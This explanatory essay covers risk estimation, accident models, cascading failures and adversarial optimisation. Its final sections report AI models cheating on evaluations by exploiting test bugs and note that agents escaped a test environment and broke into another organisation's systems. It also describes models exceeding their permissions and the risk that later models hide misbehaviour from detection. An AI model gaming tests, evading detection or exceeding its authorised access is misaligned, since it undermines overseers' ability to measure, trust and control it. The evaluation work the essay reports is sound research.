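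The shuttle's flight record was little help in choosing between these figures. Before Challenger's last launch, the programme had completed 24 flights without losing a vehicle. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of such a record was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, the probability was almost 100%. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should have given the managers' figure only a 56% chance after 24 safe flights. At 95% confidence, the record ruled out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

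Feynman preferred to estimate the risk from the record of similar rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might reduce it to somewhat below 1 in 100. A shuttle had two boosters, so a rate of 1 in 100 for each would mean losing about one flight in 50. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 62%.

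Counting safe flights also leaves out what happened during them. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned into a ring to only a third of the depth at which rings failed in an experiment. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The formula for predicting the damage was also unreliable. Some of the measurements used to fit its curve were twice as high as the curve itself, so damage twice as deep as predicted should not have been a surprise.

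Not every warning is this clear before an accident. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician and safety researcher Richard Cook argues that complex systems always run with flaws, because removing them all would cost too much and people can rarely tell in advance which ones will matter. The systems keep working because they have backups and their staff compensate. Reviews after an accident therefore nearly always find earlier near-disasters, and Cook, like Perrow, warns that hindsight makes these look more obvious than they were. If he is right, finding an old flaw after a disaster does not prove that the organisation had drifted towards danger.

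But damage that engineers had ruled out is a much more useful warning than the mere presence of a flaw, and Challenger's seals had suffered such damage. Engineers had calculated a maximum loss of 0.090 inches, and the nozzle ring lost 0.171. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, explained that the limit applied only to rings that sealed, and this one had not. That was true, but it meant that the calculation had left out the most dangerous case.

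Cook also warns that a low accident rate can encourage risky changes. Managers may bring in new technology to eliminate small, frequent failures, but it may introduce rare, catastrophic ones that take years to appear. Like Rasmussen, he wants operators to learn where performance starts to deteriorate, which requires some experience of failure. His essay makes eighteen short claims with little supporting data, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

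### Drift at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that companies developing AI are exposed to the same process. They take four mechanisms from research on earlier disasters and look for each in the AI industry:

| Mechanism | How it works | Evidence about AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | people who urge caution have to prove that there is danger | a few companies compete intensely, and so do the United States and China |
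| False assurance from past success | people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | companies rely on test scores and on earlier releases that caused no catastrophe |
| Structural secrecy | divisions and hierarchy keep information from those who could act on it | safety and product teams work apart, and some safety researchers have resigned and publicly complained that products came first |
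| Erosion of independent oversight | regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate | companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The evidence is uneven. People who resigned have given first-hand testimony, but they may be more critical than those who stayed. Competition gives companies a motive to cut corners, but it does not show that a company skipped a particular test. Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another organisation's systems. That failure was serious, but it does not by itself show that OpenAI had gradually come to accept smaller ones.

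The fourth mechanism fits AI least well, because independent oversight can erode only if it once existed, and the paper describes AI governance as embryonic. NASA had a written rule requiring a backup and waived it, while AI developers are still writing many of their rules. Having no settled standard may be just as dangerous as drifting away from one, but it is a different problem that requires someone to set a standard first.

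Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. Full evidence of drift exists only after a disaster, and the evidence so far also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. Nobody can measure a dangerous tendency in an AI system as clearly as a burned ring can be measured with a ruler. AI companies also discuss their risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and the paper partly treats companies and governments as the same kind of organisation. The researchers suggest comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies to see whether the changes follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or loosen the rules in response to competitors, which would suggest drift.

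The three historical cases in the paper, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, all ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. The selection leaves out organizations that drifted without a disaster, much as NASA's managers left out flights with undamaged rings. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in all five industries it covered, from healthcare to nuclear power. If drift is that common and disasters are rare, drift is a weak predictor of whether a company will have a disaster.

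Feynman found that NASA had loosened its rules for the shuttle's main engines much as it had for the seals, but this drift had not ended in disaster. For example, NASA allowed some turbine blades to run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks after that much use. All three main engines still worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. A useful study of drift would need many cases like this, chosen before anyone knew how they would end.

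### Accidents as a loss of control

Rasmussen came to see risk management as a control task, in which people use information about a dangerous process to keep it within safe limits. Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight ran the experiment on 27 versions of a program, built a general model of accidents on similar ideas. In her model, a *controller* gives commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. The controller may be a person, a program or an organisation, such as a regulator. The controller also needs a *process model*, its current picture of the process. In a simple thermostat, this is just a temperature reading and a record of whether the heating is on.

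An accident happens when a controller's commands fail to keep the process within safe limits, often because the controller's model of the process is wrong. This can happen without any part breaking. For example, a thermostat next to a sunny window may work perfectly and still leave the rest of the house cold.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the standard example. It disappeared during its descent to Mars on 3 December 1999. Its engines were supposed to slow the descent and shut off when sensors in the legs detected the ground. But the legs unfolded high above the surface, and the jolt could produce a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal for these sensors. The software was not supposed to act on the signals until the lander was 40 metres above the ground. It probably stored the earlier false signal, however, and shut off the engines as soon as it reached that height. Even an object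 dropped from rest at 40 metres on Mars would hit the ground at

√(2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 17 metres per second,

or about 38 miles per hour, and the lander was already moving downwards. This explanation is an inference, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

If this explanation is correct, the sensors behaved normally and the software followed its written requirements, which did not mention false signals from the unfolding legs. In the software's process model, the lander was on the ground when it was still 40 metres up. An FMEA that listed only failed parts would have missed this, because no part had to fail. More reliable sensors of the same type would not have helped.

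Leveson's definition is so broad that it is hard to think of an accident it excludes, since any accident involves something that left its safe limits. Her model is therefore difficult to test as a theory of why accidents happen. It is more useful for checking a design for dangers before anyone builds it.

### Searching for unsafe commands

Leveson's method for this search is *system-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA. It has four steps:

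1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of this drift. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an existing aircraft, which changed how it handled. To compensate, engineers added a program called MCAS to push the nose down when it pitched too steeply upward. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing gave the program more authority during development and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could not regain control, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

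For the first step, the loss is the death of people aboard, and the hazard is that the aircraft pitches towards the ground and the pilots cannot stop it. In the second step, the analyst draws MCAS and the pilots as two controllers of the same surface on the tail. MCAS receives the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air from one sensor. The pilots can feel the nose drop, but that does not tell them why. The third step applies STPA's four types of unsafe control action to the nose-down command:

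| Type | Example for the nose-down command |
|---|---|
| not given when needed | the nose is dangerously high and MCAS does nothing |
| given when unsafe | the nose is at a normal angle and MCAS pushes it down |
| given too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS pushes after the pilots have already begun to lower the nose |
| stopped too soon or continued too long | MCAS keeps pushing after the nose has come down |

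The fourth step is to look for causes. MCAS might push at a normal angle because the sensor is stuck at a high reading and there is no second sensor reading to check it against. It might push for too long because it starts again each time the pilots correct it. The pilots might mistake the dive for another fault if their training did not cover MCAS. These scenarios suggest that the program should compare two sensors, act only once, and never push harder than the pilots can counteract. Boeing's redesign after the crashes included all three changes.

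An analyst can apply the same steps to the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to keep unsafe designs out of service, but much of its feedback came from Boeing employees who did certification work on its behalf. According to a congressional investigation that Barkett and colleagues cite, the agency's managers also overruled some of their own engineers. An FMEA table has no obvious row for a regulator that receives poor information.

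All this is easy to find after two crashes. An FMEA would also have listed the sensor as a single point of failure. It might have prompted a redesign if the analyst had realised how badly the aircraft would behave and how little the pilots could do about it. The 737 MAX is therefore weaker evidence for STPA than the Mars Polar Lander, where no part had to fail.

Supporters of STPA say that it finds dangers that FMEA and fault trees miss, particularly in software and in how people use machines. This is plausible, but a longer list of dangers does not prove that a method is better, because the additions may be trivial and nobody knows how many dangers all three methods missed.

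The overlap between two teams' lists of dangers gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one team uses STPA and finds 60 real dangers, another uses FMEA and finds 40, and 30 are on both lists. The STPA team found 30 of the FMEA team's 40, or 75%. If the teams' findings are independent, the STPA team's 60 should also be about 75% of the total, which would then be about 80. Together the teams found 70, so about ten would remain. But both teams will tend to miss the dangers that are harder to think of, just as separate programmers failed on the same inputs, so the true number missed is probably higher than ten.

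STPA also does not calculate probabilities. For the cooling circuit with two pumps and one valve, an analyst could use it to find that starting the second pump might make the valve close, but the owner could not use it to work out whether a second valve was worth $2,000 a year.

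## Cascading failures

In a *cascading failure*, each failure makes others more likely, often because the surviving parts have to take on extra work. An analyst who knows that one failure can cause another still needs to find out how far the failures will spread. Perrow described tight coupling as a lack of slack between parts, and research on cascades quantifies that idea.

Suppose three power lines can each carry 100 megawatts (MW) and share a load of 180 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and keep working. If the load is about 17% higher, at 210 MW, the other two would have to carry 105 MW each, so they fail as well.

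### Counting the failures that follow

Let *λ* be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. (Earlier formulas used the same letter for a failure rate.) One initial failure causes *λ* more on average, those cause *λ*² more, and so on. If *λ* is below 1, the expected total is

*T* = 1 + *λ* + *λ*² + *λ*³ + … = 1/(1 − *λ*),

because multiplying the series by *λ* removes its first term, so *λT* = *T* − 1. This is the *branching model*, which *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies to power lines.

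Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. In the table, the number of further failures that each failure causes is assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent rare events.

| *λ* | Expected total | Stops at the first failure | More than 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | less than one in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |

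At *λ* = 0.99, half of all cascades involve only one or two failures, although the average is 100. A few very large cascades account for most of the failures.

At *λ* = 1, the chance of a cascade with more than *n* failures falls roughly as 1/√*n*, so cascades 100 times as large are only ten times as rare. This is a *power law*, in which the frequency changes as a fixed power of the size. Just below 1, sizes follow the power law up to a cutoff and then become rare much faster. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) explains that the cutoff grows as *λ* approaches 1. Above 1, a cascade may continue until no parts are left to fail, as about 18% would at *λ* = 1.1.

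Reducing *λ* from 0.99 to 0.98 therefore halves the expected total from 100 to 50, the same effect as preventing half of the initial failures. But the model treats *λ* as fixed, whereas each failure in a real grid can put more load on the remaining lines and make the next failure more likely. The model also cannot predict which line will fail next.

### How often large blackouts happen

Very large blackouts appear in the records, although they would be too rare to expect if blackouts came from independent failures. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, analysed 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found a *heavy tail*, meaning that large events are much more common than they would be if frequency fell exponentially with size. Weather had set off about half of the blackouts, but excluding those did not change the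 shape of the distribution.

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) extends the records to 22 years. For the western grid, it gives the number of blackouts to expect in 200 years. The last column below shows the number to expect if the decline between 500 and 1,000 MW continued exponentially.

| Power lost | Expected in 200 years | With an exponential decline |
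|---|---|---|
| over 500 MW | 441 | 441 |
| over 1,000 MW | 243 | 243 |
| over 5,000 MW | 45 | 2 |
| over 10,000 MW | 18 | 0.005 |

A blackout of more than 10,000 MW should therefore happen about every 11 years, compared with once in 37,000 years under the exponential decline.

Large blackouts may also do more total harm than medium ones, despite being rarer. If cost is proportional to the power lost, blackouts above 1,000 MW cost more than twice as much in total as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If large blackouts also last longer, as they appear to in the records, they cost about twelve times as much. Averages are a poor guide to blackout size. The estimated mean is about 1,500 MW, but the average for a single year comes within 500 MW of that only 15% of the time.

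### Why the tail might be heavy

In 2004, Carreras and colleagues suggested that the grid keeps moving towards its limit. Demand grew by about 2% a year, which used up spare capacity. After a blackout, engineers strengthened the parts that had failed, and then demand caught up. The two pressures could hold the grid near *λ* = 1 without anyone intending it. Physicists call this *self-organised criticality*, and their standard example is a sandpile. Grains fall on it one at a time, the slope steepens until sand slides, and the pile stays near the angle at which one more grain can start an avalanche of any size.

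The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If it is correct, the effects of old blackouts should persist, because each one changes the grid. The 2004 analysis found moderate correlations of this kind over long periods, but the longer records showed them only in the east, and the results for the west were weak and inconclusive. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* adds that nobody has clearly explained how the grid would drive itself to the critical point.

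Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, proposed that heavy tails can come from good design. For example, a forester who can cut only a few firebreaks puts most of them in the north if lightning usually strikes there. Northern fires then stay small, but a spark in the south burns a huge area. A system optimised in this way withstands the shocks its designers expected but is very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected shocks.

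This account also depends on its assumptions. *Re-inventing Willis* shows that Carlson and Doyle obtain a power law for failure sizes only by assuming other power laws. Researchers have fitted both explanations to the same North American records, so the shape of the tail does not show which is right. In a lecture, Zwart (2022) pointed out that the number of customers affected by US blackouts follows almost the same power law as the population of US cities. If blackouts tend to cut power to whole cities, the shape of the tail may come from city sizes rather than from the grid.

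All of this relies on small samples. The figure of 18 very large western blackouts in 200 years is extrapolated from about two in 22 years. The number of blackouts larger than *x* falls roughly as *x*^(−*α*), and for the western grid *α* was 0.98 ± 0.10, based on 102 blackouts. The 95% confidence interval for *α* is therefore about 0.78 to 1.18. For a blackout 100 times as large as those where the tail begins, the frequencies at the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about six. The power law fitted the power lost in eastern blackouts poorly, which Carreras and colleagues attribute to a shortage of large events. In European data, *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that a power law described only 15% of failures when measured by energy not supplied and less than 10% when measured by power lost. There is strong evidence that large blackouts are much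 more common than they would be if failures were independent, but the exact form of the tail is uncertain.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some cascades in computer services continue after their original cause has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this *metastable failure* in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A trigger briefly overloads the system, and a feedback loop then keeps it overloaded. The loop usually involves retries, in which a program that gets no answer in time sends its request again.

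*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another task cuts its capacity to 600. Requests pile up, the senders try again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because answers still arrive too late and the senders keep retrying. The service spends much of its time on requests whose senders have given up.

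At 700 new requests a second, the service can therefore either run with spare capacity or stay overloaded by retries. If each request leads to one retry, the service would recover from any temporary overload when new requests are below 500 a second, because it can handle 1,000 a second, including retries. Between 500 and 1,000, it works normally, but a bad enough shock can overload it until new requests fall below 500.

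Whether a system recovers from a shock depends partly on how long the shock lasts. Suppose senders retry after two seconds. While capacity is 600 requests a second, the queue grows by 100 requests a second, and after 12 seconds it holds 1,200, a two-second wait. If capacity returns after ten seconds, nobody has retried and the queue clears in a few more seconds. If it returns after 20 seconds, retries are already adding enough load to keep the queue from clearing. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) calls the first a safe shock and the second an unsafe shock.

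Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and the outages most often lasted four to ten hours. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, over about a decade were metastable failures. Many reports lacked detail, so classifying the failures took some judgement. Companies also rarely publish reports on small failures, so the sample shows that metastable failures can be serious, but not how common they are among all failures.

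Brooker (2021) recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it exaggerated the novelty of the idea, since control engineers and health care researchers already knew of similar problems. He is probably right about the history, but a common name still helps engineers recognise failures they had been calling retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion.

### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

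Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 because the voltage in Spain rose too high. It was the first blackout of this kind that ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had recorded in Europe. Part of the power in an alternating-current grid, called *reactive power*, moves back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, and equipment that absorbs reactive power holds it down.

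According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), operators had calmed oscillations in the grid that morning with measures that reduced the load on some lines. This raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional power stations did not give the expected support. Operators could also connect *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, but only manually. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

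The collapse then took about half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect themselves. But those in Spain had also been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the others. In the branching model's terms, *λ* had risen above 1. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Spain's upper voltage limit was also 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected.

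The automatic defences cut off customers, which is the right response when a grid has too little generation. But this could not stop the voltage from rising, and taking load off the lines tends to push it higher. This fits Carlson and Doyle's description of a system that handles expected shocks well but unexpected ones badly. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations that morning had shown the grid could survive the loss of any single component, but that result is little evidence that it could survive a sequence of losses.

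The separation from France kept the blackout out of the rest of Europe, apart from a small area near the border that briefly lost power. Within Spain and Portugal, nothing stopped the blackout before it covered the whole mainland. Portugal's transmission grid was fully working again at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00 the next morning, according to Power Peak Digest.

According to Maturana and Blackburn (2026), the final report blamed the blackout on a "perfect storm of multiple factors". Carreras and colleagues had complained years earlier that the press uses the phrase "perfect storm" even for events that a heavy tail makes likely from time to time. Their complaint is only partly fair here, because the statistics gave reason to expect a very large blackout somewhere eventually, but no reason to expect that high voltage would cause it.

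### The Amazon outage, 20 October 2025

The AWS outage began in northern Virginia at 2:48 a.m. local time on 20 October 2025. AWS ran redundant copies of a program that kept up to date the internet address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. It had checked that its set was newer than the one in use, but that check was out of date by the time it made the change. Another copy had just finished its own update and was deleting old sets, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the automation could not repair the record.

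Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued for almost 12 more hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew a lease on each one regularly, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Many leases had expired by the time DynamoDB returned, and the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It meets the definition of a metastable failure because the overload continued after its trigger had gone.

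AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the managing computers, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 all the leases were back. The delay had created a backlog in the system that connects new virtual machines to the network. Health checks then failed on machines that were working but not yet connected, so automatic safeguards removed usable capacity. Engineers switched off one of these safeguards at 9:36 a.m. The main outage ended at 2:20 p.m., although some databases remained unavailable until the following morning. The messaging service Signal was among those that went down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

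### Loosening the coupling

Spare capacity prevents many cascades, but it is expensive. In the retry example, a service with 700 new requests a second would need capacity for more than 1,400 to recover from any overload, so at least half of it would normally sit idle. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, can handle 90% of requests, so the same database can support 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Buying ten times the database capacity would prevent this, but then the cache would save almost nothing.

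Limiting retries has a much smaller drawback. If the service allows retries to add no more than 10% to the load, 700 new requests become at most 770, and the queue clears once capacity returns to 1,000. Some users see an error that another attempt might have avoided. But when only 1% of requests fail, the limit leaves room to retry all of them, so users would notice it mainly during an overload. AWS plans a similar limit for one of its systems, which will accept less work as its queue grows. Turning work away also helps a system recover, but it can inconvenience customers for hours. AWS did not begin to relax its limits on new virtual machines until 11:23 a.m.

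Isolation stops failures from crossing a boundary. Virtual machines that were already running in Virginia stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. However, those customers had to pay for the copies, which fell out of date during the outage. Isolation can also cut off help, since a grid that disconnects from its neighbours can no longer import power from them.

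Spare capacity may not last, either. If demand grows by 2% a year, it will use up a 20% increase in a grid's capacity in about nine years. Carreras and colleagues also warn that some measures that prevent small blackouts can, sometimes after a delay, make large ones more likely.

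## Chance failures and failures that something searches for

A saboteur would pick the power line whose loss would do the most damage, while a storm brings down lines regardless of the damage that follows. Engineers who calculate failure rates normally assume that parts fail, and inputs arrive, without regard to the consequences. Their estimates can be far too low if a person or an automatic process is looking for the rare case in which the system goes wrong.

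### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

The best-known names for this difference come from *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham. They studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that let a cash machine and a bank, for example, confirm each other's identity. A protocol may have only two to five messages, but it is hard to get right because its designer has to assume that an enemy controls the network and can alter any message. Such a network behaves like a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment, which Anderson and Needham called Satan's computer. They contrasted programming it with the more common problem of programming Murphy's computer. In his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook, *Security Engineering*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier explained that Murphy's computer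 suffers from random errors and mistakes, while Satan's faces an intelligent adversary who keeps trying to make it fail.

Even experts find Satan's computer hard to program. One published protocol had a serious flaw that nobody noticed for 12 years, and another, which Needham had helped design, had one that lasted 17 years. In a 2006 talk, *Satan's Computer, Revisited*, Anderson reported that people were still finding such bugs years after publication.

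Suppose a program fails on one input in a million. By the many-trials formula, someone who runs it on 1,000 random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure. An attacker who tries 1,000 random inputs a second has an even chance of finding it within 12 minutes. If the attacker understands the program well enough to rule out half of the remaining inputs with each test, about 20 tests are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The attacker can then reuse that input to make the program fail every time.

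*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more extreme example. A program takes in one kilobyte at a time, so there are roughly 10^2400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, the first failure would take about 10^2291 seconds on average to appear, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Random testing would almost certainly never reveal the problem, but someone who understood the program might still find one of the bad inputs.

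The probability that a program fails depends on both the program and the source of its inputs. The 3/*n* rule, which turns *n* successful tests in a row into an upper limit on the failure rate, works only if the test inputs resemble the ones that will arrive in use, so the limit doesn't apply when an attacker deliberately sends different ones.

### Planning for the worst

One way to plan for an opponent is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best, which is called the *worst-case rule* or *maximin*. Suppose a shopkeeper can leave $1,000 in the till overnight or pay $20 to deposit it at a bank. The most the shopkeeper can lose is $1,000 with the till and $20 with the bank, so the rule favours the bank. If burglaries happen at random, this is bad advice whenever the chance of one is below 2% a night, because the expected loss from using the till is then less than $20. But if burglars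 watch the street and pick the shops that leave money in the till, leaving it there raises the chance of a burglary, and a low rate in the past is weak evidence that the money is safe.

The decision theorists Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), call this imagined opponent "Murphy". It picks the worst environment that a decision-maker could be in. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework for studying learning that starts from a weakness in ordinary Bayesian methods. A Bayesian learner gives a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. The standard guarantees assume that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true. But a real learner is only a small part of the world and cannot calculate all of it, so the exact truth will not be on its list.

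An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just one property of the environment and leave the rest open. In the simplest version it is a set *E* of possible environments. If *U*(*π*, *e*) is the expected payoff of policy *π* in environment *e*, the learner chooses the policy with the highest value of

min *U*(*π*, *e*), taken over every *e* in *E*.

Suppose a learner can bet $1 at even odds on each digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and knows only that every second digit is 0. Betting on those digits guarantees a profit of $50 over 100 digits. The learner should not bet on the other digits, because Murphy could make every one of those bets lose.

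Assuming the worst afresh at each step can give the wrong answer, as Diffractor and Kosoy show with a coin. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "heads" or "tails". Under the first set of rules, the player earns one point for naming the side that is showing. Under the second, a coin showing tails earns half a point whatever the player says, and a coin showing heads earns one point only if the player says "tails". The player doesn't know which rules apply. When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" helps under the first rules and makes no difference under the second, so the only hard decision is what to say when it shows heads:

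| Answer to heads | Expected score, first rules | Expected score, second rules | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the worst-case rule favours answering "tails". Once the coin shows heads, either answer could earn 0 or 1, so a player who considers only the remaining payoffs has no reason to prefer one. Diffractor and Kosoy solve this by having players also track what they would have earned under each set of rules if the coin had landed tails. The totals then match those in the table, and the player sticks to the original plan.

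### Limits on Murphy

The worst-case rule is useless if it covers everything that could conceivably happen. A person who goes out may die in a car crash, and a person who stays at home may die in a fire, so the rule either forbids nearly everything or ranks the options equally. Infra-Bayesianism responds by letting Murphy choose only from a limited set. The learner gives ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one.

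A discussion under Diffractor and Kosoy's post tests this reply on a gambler who might die in a meteor strike. The gambler gives a 95% probability to the game going normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen. The worst case under the second hypothesis is the meteor strike. If the strike would make every action equally worthless, it doesn't affect which action is best, and the gambler can ignore it. A reader objected that some actions, such as saying goodbye to loved ones, would keep their value.

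The gambler's choice can depend on how much weight the meteor gets, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that gambling straight away is worth 100 in a normal game and 0 if the meteor comes, while phoning home first is worth 99 in a normal game and 10 if the meteor comes. Under a pure worst-case rule, the gambler phones, because 10 is more than 0. With a 5% weight on the meteor, gambling scores 95 and phoning 94.55, so the gambler gambles straight away. With a 10% weight, gambling scores 90 and phoning 90.1, so the gambler phones first.

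The reply therefore works, but the result then depends on the probabilities and on which environments are in the set. If the real danger is outside the set, the guarantee does not cover it, much as a fault tree does not include a cause that the analyst left out.

### A search without an enemy

A search can find flaws even if nobody intends harm. Yudkowsky argues that the adversary matters less than *optimisation*, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular results.

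Suppose a company generates 1,000 versions of a program, runs them through an automatic test and keeps the one with the highest score. Each version has a one in 1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the test, and any version that does so gets the top score. The probability that the company ends up with such a version is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Versions tested | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw |
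|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The same formula applies to a rare failure over many flights, but the result here is worse. If an aircraft part fails once in 1,000 flights, the other 999 flights are still safe. A company that keeps only the highest-scoring version discards the 999 whose scores were accurate. Testing more versions makes the problem worse, even though it looks more careful.

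The size of the effect depends on how much exploiting the flaw raises a version's score. If scores follow a bell-shaped curve and exploiting the flaw adds only one standard deviation, there is about a 2% chance that the best of 1,000 versions exploits it. That is still around 20 times the rate among all versions.

A second test helps, but less if the company also uses it to select. Suppose one exploiting version in ten would pass the second test too, and the company works down the ranking until it finds a version that passes. One version in 10,000 now beats both tests, so the chance of choosing one from 1,000 falls to about 10%. With 10,000 versions, the chance is 63% again. A final test that the company runs only once avoids this, but if the company restarts the search after every bad result, the final test becomes part of the search.

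### Measuring a model that cheats

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It normally estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

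In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimated time horizon depended mostly on how it scored those attempts:

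| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

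METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is sensible, but the scores came from OpenAI, and such measurements are partly meant to check the trend. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. But METR warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour in later models could be a bad sign, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose that of 100 versions of a model, 50 cheat and get caught, five cheat without getting caught, and 45 are honest. If the developer discards every version it catches, the detected rate of cheating falls from 50% to zero.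 The true rate also falls, from 55% to 10%, but the developer detects none of the remaining cheating.

Later results are better on one measure but no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built the test itself after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the test covers a narrower question than METR's. Even no failures in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

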